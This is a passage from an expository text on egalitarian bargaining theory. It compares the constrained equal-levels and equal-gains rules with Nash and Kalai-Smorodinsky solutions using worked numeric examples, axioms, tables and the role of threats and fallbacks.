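Jaffray and Mongin (2003) point out in *Constrained Egalitarianism in a Simple Redistributive Model* that economists reason about consumers in a similar way. Economists first describe a shopper's preferences among all conceivable baskets of goods, and then ask which baskets she can afford. A small budget changes what she buys but not what she prefers. An egalitarian can likewise rank every division by how equal the final levels are, and then choose the highest-ranked one that all the parties will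 accept.

### Raising the poorest first

The constrained equal-levels rule applies this idea by raising the poorest party first, so when A and B share 100 units, A ends up with 60 and B with 40.

If a party C with a fallback of 30 joins and the three share 130 units, the surplus is still 30. Under the constrained rule, raising B from 10 to C's level takes 20 units, and B and C split the other 10, so the parties end at (60, 35, 35). Equal gains would give (70, 20, 40), and equal levels would give each party 43⅓, which A would refuse. C does better under equal gains than under the constrained rule, so C has a selfish reason to object to the constrained rule, as A does, even though C isn't the strongest party.

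With more than two parties, people can disagree about which division is more equal. Calleja and colleagues use a strict test, the Lorenz criterion. One division of a total is more equal than another if its poorest party has at least as much, its two poorest parties together have at least as much, and so on, with at least one of these sums larger. Under the constrained rule the poorest party has 35 and the poorest two have 70, while under equal gains the figures are 20 and 60. For many pairs of divisions, neither is more equal by this test. But Calleja and colleagues prove that the constrained division is more equal than every other division of the same total in which nobody loses. Someone who accepts the participation constraint and wants levels to be as equal as possible therefore doesn't have to choose between measures of inequality.

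### What singles the rule out

Calleja and colleagues also prove that, among rules under which nobody loses, only the constrained rule meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the parties receive the whole surplus.
- **Path independence:** the result is the same whether the surplus arrives all at once or in instalments, if the parties divide each instalment according to what they have by then.
- **Less first:** a party gains nothing if its fallback exceeds another party's by at least the whole surplus.

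When A and B share 100, the surplus of 30 is smaller than A's lead of 50, so A gets nothing under less first, and B gets all 30 by efficiency. If they share 140, the surplus is 70, which exceeds A's lead, so less first no longer applies directly. But path independence lets us divide the 70 into instalments of 50 and 20. Under less first, the 50 goes to B, which brings both parties to 60. The three conditions together imply that parties in equal positions receive equal amounts, so each gets 10 of the remaining 20, and they end at (70, 70). Without path independence, a rule could give B the whole 70 because B started out poorer, which would reverse the inequality to (60, 80).

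Equal gains satisfies efficiency and path independence and violates only less first, as Calleja and colleagues remark in their later paper. A defender of equal gains will therefore reject less first, and the theorem gives no independent reason to accept it. Path independence makes less first stronger than it looks. On its own, less first applies only when one party is far ahead. But path independence lets us divide any surplus into instalments that are small compared with the gap, and less first then gives every instalment to the poorer party until the gap closes. Many people would agree that if a millionaire and a beggar have $100 to share, the beggar should get all of it. Someone who agrees but wants David to gain something from the duo has to give up path independence or find a difference between the cases.

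The two cases do differ, because the millionaire did nothing to produce the $100, while David's playing helps to produce the duo's income. To support their rule, Calleja and colleagues cite the real practices of giving larger scholarships to poorer families and more aid to those who suffer most in a disaster, but the recipients didn't produce that money either. These practices show that people often put the poorest first, but they provide little evidence about partners who create a surplus together.

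### When groups can leave

When an agreement has three or more parties, several of them can leave together, not just one alone. Dutta and Ray developed their theory for this problem. They imagine egalitarians who choose a rule of division before they know what each of them will be able to produce, but who know that they will act selfishly once the rule is in force. Equal division then fails whenever a group could produce more on its own than its members' equal shares add up to, because they could leave and all be better off.

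Dutta and Ray assume that the people who left would have to divide what they produced by the same egalitarian rule. They compare this to an economy of worker-run firms where one constitution fixes how every firm shares its surplus. Workers who leave to start a new firm can't promise one another whatever shares they like, because the constitution applies to the new firm too.

The rule therefore has to start from the smallest groups. A person alone gets whatever that person can produce. For each pair, the rule selects the most equal division that neither member would leave. For three people, it selects the most equal division that no person or pair would block. A pair can block only by using the division already selected for it, and only if that makes neither member worse off and at least one better off. The rule then applies the same procedure to larger and larger groups, up to the whole society.

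Dutta and Ray prove that at most one division survives, even though the Lorenz criterion can't rank every pair. Suppose that two different divisions, X and Y, both survived. Let A be the best-off party under X among those whose levels differ between the two, and suppose that A has more under Y. Transferring a little from A to poorer parties would make Y more equal. Since Y survived, some group must be able to block the changed division. That group must include A and none of the parties that received the transfer, and its own egalitarian division must give its members exactly what they had under Y. But then nobody in the group would do worse than under X, and at least one member would do better, so the group could have blocked X. A similar argument covers the case where A has more under X. Egalitarians who measure inequality differently will therefore still choose the same division, provided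 they all count a transfer from a richer party to a poorer one as an improvement.

The division is easy to find in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. One finds the group with the highest average output per member (the largest one, if there is a tie) and gives each member that average. One then repeats this for everyone else, counting as a group's output only what it would add to the output of those who already have their shares.

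In a firm of the kind Dutta and Ray analyse, three workers might produce 60, 40 and 30, with a setup cost of 15 whatever the firm's size. The first worker alone would have 45 after paying this cost. The best pair would average 42.5 and all three would average 38⅓, so the first worker gets 45. The second would then add 40 and the third 30, so the three workers receive (45, 40, 30).

The most productive worker thus pays the whole set-up cost and is no worse off than in a firm of one. Equal gains would have each worker pay 5, for levels of (55, 35, 25). If we considered only what each worker could get alone, the constrained rule would give (45, 35, 35). But the first two workers would have 80 between them and could produce 85 without the third. To keep them from leaving together, the rule moves 5 units from the least productive worker to the second.

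For convex games, Dutta and Ray prove that their solution always exists, that it lies in the *core* (the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving), and that it is more equal than any other division in the core. Calleja and colleagues add that if the total grows but smaller groups can produce no more than before, the solution divides the increase by the constrained rule. If the three workers together produced 10 more, the third worker would get all of it.

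Other games may have no solution. Suppose that P can produce 100 with Q, with R or with both, and that Q and R can produce nothing without P. A pair would split its 100 equally, so a three-way division survives only if P gets more than 50. P could get 50.1, but 50.01 would be more equal, and 50.001 more equal still, so no surviving division is the most equal. Dutta and Ray note that a solution would exist if a group could block only by making every member strictly better off. Here it would give 50 to P and 25 each to Q and R, though they add that this version of the theory has very different properties.

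The core of this game contains only (100, 0, 0), because if Q or R has anything, P can offer the other one slightly more to join it alone. Respecting every group's freedom to leave, on whatever terms it likes, can therefore eliminate equality altogether. Choosing the most equal division in the core can also make a party poorer when the total grows. Calleja and colleagues show, in effect, that if the three together could produce 200 instead of 100, the most equal division in the core would be 66⅔ each, so P would lose a third of its income. The core may also contain several divisions that the Lorenz criterion can't rank. Jaffray and Mongin give an example with (15, 15, 25, 45) and (10, 20, 30, 40), where the poorest party does better in the first division but the three poorest together do better in the second.

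Dutta and Ray also explain why an egalitarian should look at levels. If someone gives A 50 units before the talks, and A keeps them whether or not the talks succeed, neither party's bargaining position changes. A theory that predicts what selfish bargainers will do should therefore ignore the gift, as equal gains does. But suppose people of equal wealth are sharing the cost of a public facility, and one of them becomes twice as rich. Dutta and Ray think any egalitarian rule must satisfy at least the principle that "the rich should pay more", and a rule that ignores the gift can't satisfy it.

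Dutta and Ray's solution satisfies it only up to a point. In one of their examples, three people want a facility that costs 9. Equal gains charges each of them 3, while their solution charges the richest 5, the next 3 and the poorest 1. The richest person pays 5 however rich they are, because at a higher price they would rather build a smaller facility alone. The poorest person pays half of their wealth, so if the richest person is rich enough, they pay a much smaller fraction of theirs.

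### Leaving by choice and breaking down by accident

The divisions (60, 40) and (75, 25) also follow from two theories of bargaining in which nobody cares about equality. In both theories, the parties take turns making offers until one party accepts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguish the theories in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by why the parties want to settle. In one theory they are impatient, and in the other they fear that something will end the talks before they agree.

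Take impatience first. Let a unit received one round later be worth δ units now to either party, where δ is slightly below 1, and suppose for the moment that neither can leave. If the party making the offer keeps x units, the other can refuse, make the next offer and keep x a round later, which is worth δx now. The first party therefore has to offer δx:

100 − x = δx, so x = 100/(1 + δ)

When δ is 0.99, the first party keeps about 50.25, and as the delay between offers shrinks, the division approaches (50, 50).

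Now suppose A can refuse an offer, break off the talks and take 60 elsewhere. Staying is worth only about 50 to A, so B must offer 60 and keeps 40. If A could get only 30 elsewhere, B could ignore the threat to leave, because A wouldn't give up 50 for 30. B's own fallback of 10 makes no difference for the same reason. An exit that a party may choose matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying, a principle often called "deal-me-out". In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) contrast this principle with the common practice of treating such exits as the starting point for dividing gains, and find that it predicted outcomes well by comparison.

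Suppose instead that delay costs nothing, but that after every refusal there is a probability p that some outside event ends the talks and leaves A with 60 and B with 10. Each party has its fallback in any case, so a refusal puts only the surplus of 30 at risk. If the party making the offer gains g, the other can refuse and gain g in the next round with probability 1 − p. The offer must match that:

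30 − g = (1 − p)g, so g = 30/(2 − p)

With a 1% risk, g is about 15.08. As the risk shrinks, both gains approach 15, and the division approaches (75, 25).

In Moulin's duo, the choice between these theories depends on what pushes David and Teresa to agree. If their old jobs stay open and the only pressure is that they earn nothing during the talks, David gets only what his old job would pay him. If they can wait comfortably but the concert hall may book somebody else, sending both back to their old jobs, they split the surplus equally.

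### Where the 50–50 starting point comes from

Deal-me-out resembles the constrained equal-levels rule in that it starts from (50, 50) and moves away only as far as A's exit requires, but its starting point comes from assumptions about delay, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) set out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. One assumption is that the parties are equally patient. If delay reduces the value of an agreement twice as fast for B as for A, the outcome is (66⅔, 33⅓) without A having to leave. Since a poor party often has more trouble waiting, the starting point may favour the richer one. If each party instead loses a fixed amount per round of delay, the party that loses less gets all or nearly all of the total.

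The other assumption is that neither party receives anything while the talks are deadlocked. Suppose instead that A and B receive income at rates of 60 and 10 until they agree, and are bargaining over a joint income of 100. They then lose only the extra 30 by delaying. If they are equally patient, they split it equally, which gives (75, 25) again. Binmore and colleagues make the same point about strikes, where the relevant payoffs are what each side receives while the strike lasts. So the bargaining argument supports (60, 40) when A must abandon the talks to get its fallback, but it favours equal gains when A keeps receiving its fallback during the talks.

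The prediction also depends on when A may leave. If A can leave immediately after B refuses A's own offer, A can present the offer as final, and B believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others. With three reasonably patient parties, every division can be an equilibrium, so such bargaining gives no particular support to (60, 35, 35). Binmore and colleagues write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. At most, an egalitarian can learn from it that A may well settle for 60.

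### A party that gains nothing

A gains nothing at (60, 40), but the bargaining model still predicts that A will sign. If A might refuse 60, B would offer slightly more, but half of any extra amount would also be enough to get A to sign, so no extra amount is B's best offer. The only consistent prediction is that B offers exactly 60 and A accepts.

The complaint that the division is unfair to A is harder to answer. In the firm, the most productive worker has 45, the same as in a firm of one, while each of the others has 15 more than they would alone because the first worker pays for the set-up. The first worker may well ask why only the other two should benefit. An egalitarian about levels will answer that the first worker is still the best paid. The need for consent can't settle the matter, since the first worker would sign at either 45 or 55.

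The constrained rule also gives A little reason to make the agreement productive, because A stays at 60 as the total rises from 70 to 120 and every extra unit goes to B. Suppose the total is 80, but A could raise it to 120 by working harder, which would be as bad for A as losing 5 units. Under the constrained rule A wouldn't do the extra work, and B would get 20. Under equal gains A's share would rise from 65 to 85, so A would do the work, and B, the poorer party, would get 35.

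A supporter of equal levels can treat A's willingness to work as one more limit on equality. B could offer A 66 units if the total reaches 120. Allowing for the burden of the extra work, A would be 1 unit better off than at 60, and B would have 54.

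## Which rules leave nobody worse off, and what singles out equal gains

When A and B share 100 units, equal gains selects (75, 25) and the constrained rule selects (60, 40), but both would also sign at (66, 34). The participation constraint only sets a range of acceptable divisions, so choosing one of them requires other grounds.

### The acceptable range

In the original 100-unit example, equal gains, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all give (75, 25). They can give different divisions if each extra unit for B means two fewer for A, as in the example in which Gauthier's rule gave A 80 units. A's level plus twice B's level can then be at most 120, and the fallbacks are still 60 and 10. If the parties waste nothing and neither falls below its fallback, the possible divisions run from (60, 30), where B gets the whole benefit of cooperation, to (100, 10), where A does.

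*Nash's rule* maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Here A's gain plus twice B's gain comes to 40, so the product is largest when A gains 20 and B gains 10. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky rule*, which is the same as Gauthier's when there are two parties, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that fraction is half, so A gains 20 of a possible 40 and B gains 10 of a possible 20.

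| Rule | Levels | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal levels | (40, 40) | (−20, 30) |
| Constrained equal levels | (60, 30) | (0, 20) |
| Equal gains | (73.3, 23.3) | (13.3, 13.3) |
| Nash | (80, 20) | (20, 10) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (80, 20) | (20, 10) |

Every rule except equal levels satisfies the participation constraint, including the constrained rule, which is also egalitarian. The argument's fourth premise, that equal gains is the only egalitarian rule that satisfies the constraint, is therefore false.

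Rules that have nothing to do with equality can also leave nobody worse off. Maximizing the sum of the levels subject to the participation constraint gives (100, 10), because each unit B gives up lets A have two more. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a rule that maximizes the sum of the parties' gains, each expressed as a fraction of the largest gain that party could have. In this example, that sum is 1 at every point from (60, 30) to (100, 10), so the rule ranks all these points equally.

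Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule agree here only because each unit B gains always takes the same amount from A. They differ in Kıbrıs's tariff example when the candidate country is more risk-averse than the European Union. If each could get at most 1, Kıbrıs calculates that Nash's rule gives the Union 0.67 and the country 0.58, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 0.62. More generally, according to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), Nash's rule tends to respond more strongly to a bargaining advantage.

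### What Kalai added

Kalai gave the best-known derivation of equal gains in his 1977 paper. In the version that Kıbrıs proves for two parties, equal gains is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Weak efficiency:** no available division would make every party better off.
- **Symmetry:** parties in identical positions get the same.
- **Monotonicity:** if more options become available and the fallbacks stay the same, nobody ends up worse off.
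- **Translation invariance:** if we add a constant to a party's fallback and to all its possible levels, its final level rises by that constant and nobody else's changes.

The proof starts by subtracting the fallbacks, which translation invariance allows, and working with gains alone. In the 120-unit example, the largest equal gains are 13.3 each. If neither party could gain more than 13.3, but any combination of gains up to that limit were possible, the parties would be in identical positions, so by symmetry and weak efficiency each would gain 13.3. The real options include all of these and more, so by monotonicity neither party may gain less than 13.3. Neither can gain more unless the other gains less, so the rule must give each party 13.3.

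Equal gains satisfies the participation constraint, but that constraint isn't one of the four conditions in Kalai's theorem. We should therefore ask which of the four excludes each of the other rules.

Monotonicity excludes Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If a regulation caps A's level at 75, Nash's rule gives (75, 22.5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives about (70.9, 24.5). When the regulation is lifted, both rules move to (80, 20), so B loses from a change that only added options. Equal gains gives (73.3, 23.3) with or without the regulation.

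The constrained equal-levels rule is also monotone. It raises the poorest party first and stops when the options run out, so adding options can only let it go further. It also satisfies weak efficiency and symmetry. Even the unconstrained equal-levels rule satisfies these three conditions, although A would refuse its result. Only translation invariance distinguishes the three egalitarian rules from one another.

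Suppose someone gives B 50 units that B will keep whether or not the talks succeed. A and B now both have fallbacks of 60, and the benefits of cooperation are unchanged. Equal gains still adds 13.3 to each fallback. The constrained rule gave B the whole benefit before the gift, but now it also gives each party 13.3, because B is no longer poorer. Dutta and Ray's principle that the rich should pay more therefore conflicts with translation invariance.

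Some statements of Kalai's theorem leave the condition implicit in the set-up. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, sets every fallback to zero and restates the result without symmetry. The remaining conditions lead to the *proportional* rules, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. Adding symmetry would make that ratio one to one. But when every fallback is zero, equal gains and the constrained rule always give the same division, so a theorem stated this way gives no reason to prefer either when the fallbacks differ.

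### Agreeing in stages

Kalai also derived the proportional rules using a *step-by-step* condition, an approach that seems closer to how people negotiate. Parties often settle the easier issues first and then treat that settlement as the starting point for the rest. The condition, which resembles path independence, requires them to end up where they would have if they had settled everything at once.

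Suppose that in the first stage A's level plus twice B's can be at most 110, and A cannot go above 70. Both Nash's rule and equal gains select (70, 20). In the second stage the limit rises to 120, the cap on A is removed, and (70, 20) becomes the new pair of fallbacks. Equal gains then gives (73.3, 23.3), the same as in a single negotiation. Nash's rule gives (75, 22.5), but in a single negotiation it would have given (80, 20). Under Nash's rule, A would prefer a single negotiation and B would prefer stages, so they would have to bargain over the agenda too.

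If participation is voluntary, so that each party can refuse at each stage, nobody can end the second stage with less than they secured in the first. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, uses this kind of reasoning to derive monotonicity. If a rule gives the same result in stages as it does all at once, and never leaves anyone below the last agreement, then adding options can't make any party worse off.

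This still doesn't favour equal gains over the constrained rule, which also satisfies the condition because each stage starts where the previous one stopped. Here the constrained rule gives (60, 25) in the first stage and then raises B to 30, the same result as in a single negotiation.

The step-by-step condition also admits some odd rules. Rachmilevitch points out that a rule under which the parties never agree satisfies it, because they remain at their fallbacks after every stage. According to *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, a monotone version of the condition is also compatible with maximizing the sum of the parties' levels subject to the participation constraint, which here gives A everything.

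### Whether every party must gain

Party A gains nothing at (60, 30), so one could exclude the constrained rule by requiring every party to end strictly above its fallback. This requirement is stronger than the participation constraint, but it is more plausible as a condition of free agreement than translation invariance, because a party that gains nothing might not bother to negotiate.

Rachmilevitch gives a practical reason for something like it. Suppose the parties know their fallbacks but are waiting to learn whether extra options will become available, and the talks might collapse in the meantime. He requires that they can always sign an interim agreement that improves both fallbacks without changing the final outcome, whether or not the extra options appear. Together with the participation constraint, translation invariance and a continuity condition, this requirement leads to the proportional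 rules. The constrained rule fails the requirement because any interim agreement that raised A's fallback above 60 would also raise A's final level.

But only B needs this insurance. If the talks collapse, A has 60, which is what the constrained rule would have given it. An interim agreement at (60, 20) would protect B and leave the final outcome at (60, 30). The requirement excludes the constrained rule only because it requires that both parties be insured.

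Requiring everyone to gain can also support a rule other than equal gains. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, combines this requirement with three of the conditions Nash used to derive his rule: symmetry, *scale invariance* and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Scale invariance means that changing the units used to measure a party's utility shouldn't affect the real outcome. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't affect it either. Roth proves that only Nash's rule meets all four conditions.

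Nash had also assumed efficiency, but Roth derives it from his other assumptions. Suppose a rule gave A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 5 when they could have had 20 and 10. If we measure both parties' gains in units twice as large, all the numbers halve. The (20, 10) they could have had becomes (10, 5), and every pair of numbers that is possible after the change was also possible before it. Since (10, 5) was the choice from the larger set and is still available, the rule must choose it again. But by scale invariance the rule must choose half of its original numbers, (5, 2.5). It can't choose both, so the rule must have been efficient.

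If both gains were zero, halving them would change nothing and the contradiction would not arise, so Roth has to assume that the parties gain. He adds that the ordinary participation constraint is enough for his theorem if we also exclude the rule that always leaves the parties at their fallbacks. An argument from voluntary participation can therefore lead to either (80, 20) or (73.3, 23.3), depending on the other conditions.

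If we reject scale invariance because we think we can compare A's units with B's, the requirement that everyone must gain doesn't imply equal gains. Consider a rule under which the poorer party gains two units for every unit the richer party gains until their levels are equal, after which they gain equally. In the 120-unit example, A gains 8 and B gains 16, for levels of (68, 26). This rule is efficient, symmetric and monotone, satisfies the step-by-step condition, and lets both parties gain. With a ratio of 100 to 1, it would give about (60.2, 29.9). So the requirement that everyone must gain excludes the constrained rule but not rules that come as close to it as we like.

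(The ratio matters. A fixed bonus of one unit for A would fail the step-by-step condition, because A could collect it at every stage and would ask for as many stages as possible.)

One could ask for a stronger guarantee than that each party gains something. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, study a guarantee that gives each of two parties at least half of the most it could gain. They choose the division closest to equal gains that meets this guarantee. The constrained equal-levels rule has the same structure, but with a different aim and a different limit. In the 120-unit example, the guarantee requires a gain of 20 for A and 10 for B, and only (80, 20) meets it. Equal gains gives A only a third of its possible 40, so if free agreement required this guarantee, it would count against equal gains as well.

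### Fallbacks that nobody uses

Equal gains and the constrained rule also differ when B's fallback improves but is still worse than the agreement. Suppose B's fallback rises from 10 to 20 and the options stay the same. Equal gains then gives B more, moving from (73.3, 23.3) to (66.7, 26.7). The constrained rule stays at (60, 30), because it already gives B more than 20.

*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) makes the first pattern a requirement, so a party's final level must rise whenever its fallback rises. For two parties, this requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and some other standard conditions together single out equal gains. With three or more parties, a further condition is needed.

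Even Nash's rule can violate this requirement. Suppose that beyond 80 units for A, each further unit reduces B's level by two units instead of half a unit. Nash's rule then gives (80, 20) whether A's fallback is 60 or 70, because moving either way from that point reduces the product of the gains. Under equal gains, the same increase in A's fallback raises A's level from 73.3 to 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fails the independence condition instead. If a regulation limited A to 80 units, (80, 20) would still be possible, but the rule would move from there to (73.3, 23.3) because the most A could gain had fallen.

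Voluntary participation gives little support to the requirement. B's right to refuse guarantees it at least its fallback, so when the fallback rises to 20, B can insist on 20. But B already gets 30 under the constrained rule, and its threat to refuse would become more credible only if its fallback exceeded 30. A higher fallback might still help B in bargaining if an accident could end the talks, as in the theory of breakdown that led to (75, 25). That theory describes what bargainers can get from each other under particular conditions, but it doesn't show that a rule violates anyone's right to refuse by ignoring an unused fallback.

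### Comparing levels

That leaves translation invariance, which excludes both the constrained rule and the two-to-one rule. A defender of equal gains might derive it from consent as follows. Whether a party accepts an agreement depends on the difference between what it would get and its fallback. Adding 50 units to both amounts changes neither the difference nor the decision, so it should not change how the parties divide the benefits.

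The last step doesn't follow. The gift doesn't change which pairs of gains the parties would accept, and every rule that respects the participation constraint allows for this. But the parties still have to choose among those pairs, and the right to refuse doesn't prevent them from taking their wealth into account. If ten people each have a veto over where the group eats, and three restaurants are left after the vetoes, they can choose the cheapest one for the sake of whoever has the least money.

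A better argument for translation invariance is that we may know how much each party gains without knowing how well off it is. This is roughly the case with willingness to pay, which Rachmilevitch mentions as a concrete interpretation of utility, since we can ask what A would pay for an improvement without deciding how well A's life is going. With only that information, we can apply equal gains but not equal levels.

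This defence of equal gains works only if we can compare gains between parties but not levels. Someone who thinks utility numbers represent only a party's preferences will say that the units are as arbitrary as the zero point, and will be drawn to Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. For some benefits, gains may be comparable when levels are not. That is hard to believe about Teresa and David, since we learn what each gained by subtracting one known income from another.

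Allowing levels to count also doesn't guarantee a more equal result. Rachmilevitch constructs a rule that, when the parties' fallbacks are far apart, gives the stronger party two units of gain for each unit the weaker party gains. The rule violates translation invariance but meets all his other conditions. Both parties would accept the result, which would be (80, 20) for A and B if their fallbacks count as far enough apart. An egalitarian who rejects translation invariance still has to argue that levels should count in favour of the poorer party.

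These differences are easy to miss in a standard comparison of bargaining rules. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) assess six rules against seven properties before testing them in the laboratory. The rules include equal gains and deal-me-out, which, as they define it, coincides with the constrained equal-levels rule when there are two parties. Both rules satisfy efficiency, the participation constraint, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a form of monotonicity, but fail scale invariance and the guarantee of half the possible gain. They match on all seven properties because the list omits the three on which they differ.

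The last three rows of the following table list those properties. The table covers two parties, on the assumption that when nothing is wasted, one can gain only if the other loses.

| Property | Equal levels | Constrained equal levels | Equal gains | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ends below its fallback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses when options are added | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
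| Negotiating in stages gives the same result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing options that were not chosen changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The units of each party's scale don't matter | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every party always gains | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A higher fallback always raises a party's level | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A gift kept in any case doesn't affect the gains | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

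## Which status quo counts, and what threats do to it

The rules in the last table take the parties' fallbacks as given. In practice, parties argue about what their fallbacks are, and sometimes change them before the talks begin. A guarantee that nobody will be worse off than without an agreement can therefore be worth little. People who hand over their wallets at gunpoint are better off than if they had refused, but only because the robber made refusing dangerous.

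At least four positions could count as "without an agreement". Suppose A and B already trade and have 65 and 20 units today. If they fail to agree on how to share the 100 units, the trade will end and they will have the usual 60 and 10. A might also threaten to spend 5 units destroying B's remaining 10, which would leave them with 55 and 0. Finally, suppose A once took 20 of its 60 units from B by force. If it hadn't, they would have 40 and 30 without an agreement.

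| Baseline | Fallbacks | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each has today | (65, 20) | (72.5, 27.5) | (65, 35) |
| What would follow a refusal | (60, 10) | (75, 25) | (60, 40) |
| What would follow if A carried out its threat | (55, 0) | (77.5, 22.5) | (55, 45) |
| What would follow a refusal if A had never robbed B | (40, 30) | (55, 45) | (50, 50) |

Equal gains gives B from 22.5 to 45 units here, depending on the baseline, so the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice between the two rules. The need for consent favours the second baseline, because A will compare any offer with what it would actually have after refusing. The 65 units A has today are irrelevant if it can't keep them, and the theft is irrelevant if nobody can make A return what it took. The third baseline matters if A can convince B that it would carry out the threat.

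### Braithwaite's musicians

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to use game theory formally on an ethical problem. His lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), is about two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. On any evening, both, one or neither of them can play. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite concludes that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

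Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains the method, which builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. One calculates Luke's lead over Matthew for every combination of strategies, then imagines a contest in which Luke tries to maximize this lead and Matthew tries to minimize it. The result is the starting point. From there, the two men cooperate to make themselves as well off as they can without changing the lead.

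If we measure the lead as a simple difference, keeping it constant means both men gain the same amount. The scheme is then the equal-gains rule, with fallbacks that depend on each man's power to make the other worse off. It needs a common unit for their preferences, and Braithwaite derives one from the geometry of the problem. Suppes doubts that the geometry would persuade the two men to take an arbitrator's advice.

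Rawls objected in 1958 that Matthew gets more evenings only because he prefers the din to silence. In Rawls's variant of the example, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke plays violin sonatas. Braithwaite's method then lets Matthew play as often as he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists behave, but he thought an account of fairness couldn't simply take people's preferences and relative positions as given. His remedy was to have people commit themselves to principles before they know which cases the principles will apply to.

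A defender of equal gains could reply that Luke benefits more from a timetable, since he suffers more without one, and that Matthew's extra evenings only equalize their gains. But equalizing gains also gives A 75 units and B 25, so anyone who finds 26 evenings to 17 unfair for Rawls's reason should also doubt that division.

### Choosing a threat

Matthew's advantage comes from his tastes, but parties can also choose their threats. Nash extended his theory of bargaining to cover this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each party first commits to a threat it must carry out if talks fail. The parties then bargain with the results of those threats as their fallbacks. Nash assumes that they can enforce any agreement they reach.

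When two parties can transfer units without loss, Nash's rule and equal gains give the same division:

A's level = (total + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

A therefore wants to be as far ahead of B as possible if the talks fail, and B wants to limit A's lead. By threatening to spend 5 of its own units to destroy B's 10, A increases its lead from 50 to 55, and the division moves from (75, 25) to (77.5, 22.5). The threat helps A because A would lose less than B if it were carried out. If B believes the threat and signs, A does not have to spend the 5 units.

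B may have a threat of its own. Suppose B could spend 2 units to destroy 10 of A's. The fallbacks then depend on who makes a threat:

| | B makes no threat | B makes its threat |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | (60, 10), a lead of 50 | (50, 8), a lead of 42 |
| A makes its threat | (55, 0), a lead of 55 | (45, 0), a lead of 45 |

A's threat increases its lead over B, and B's threat reduces that lead, whatever the other party does. Both therefore make threats and settle on (72.5, 27.5). A would have done better if neither could make threats.

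These threats work only if the parties can commit to carrying them out. Once the talks have failed, A would rather have 60 units than 55, so it has no reason to destroy anything. The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He understood a threat as an action that brings a party no gain in itself, since anything the party would do anyway is already part of the fallback. A threat is easier to believe when the parties will deal with each other again, because A may want a reputation for keeping its word.

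### What each rule rewards

The constrained equal-levels rule gives A no reason to threaten B. As long as A's fallback is more than an equal share, A gets exactly its fallback, so lowering B's fallback does not help A. If A commits to spending 5 units on destroying B's 10, A's fallback drops to 55, and the division moves from (60, 40) to (55, 45).

But the constrained rule gives B more reason to threaten A than equal gains does. If only B makes a threat, the fallbacks are (50, 8). The constrained rule then gives (50, 50), so B gains 10 units from the threat, while under equal gains it would gain only 4. The constrained rule protects the weaker party from threats but not the stronger one. An egalitarian may not mind this. A state that can tax away 10 of A's units after a refusal has the same effect on the division, and whether we call that enforcement or a threat depends on whether the state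 has a right to the money.

A can also improve its own fallback. Business partners sometimes use company time to approach other firms so that they have an alternative if the partnership ends. Suppose A uses 4 of the 100 shared units to raise its fallback from 60 to 70. That leaves 96 units to share and a surplus of only 16.

| What A does | Total | Fallbacks | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels |
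|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | (60, 10) | (75, 25) | (60, 40) |
| Threatens B's fallback | 100 | (55, 0) | (77.5, 22.5) | (55, 45) |
| Builds up its own fallback | 96 | (70, 10) | (78, 18) | (70, 26) |

A benefits from this under both rules, by 3 units under equal gains and by 10 under the constrained rule. A also has a stronger incentive to waste shared resources under the constrained rule. If raising A's fallback to 70 used up 20 shared units instead of 4, no surplus would remain, and both rules would give (70, 10). A would still be 10 units better off under the constrained rule but 5 worse off under equal gains, so A would have an incentive to do it only under the constrained rule.

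So equal gains rewards A for harming B's fallback. The constrained rule doesn't, but it rewards A more than equal gains does for improving its own fallback. This weakness is more serious in one respect, because A doesn't have to convince B of anything when it will gladly take its 70 units if the talks fail.

A higher fallback always raises a party's level under equal gains, as it does under the rule Lahiri (1988) proposes in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*. This may well be reasonable when fallbacks are fixed, but when parties can change them, it gives each a reason to spend resources doing so. The parties could agree to count A's fallback as 60 whatever A does later, but once A can get 70 elsewhere, it will refuse 60 unless something holds it to the agreement.

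### Desperation without a threat

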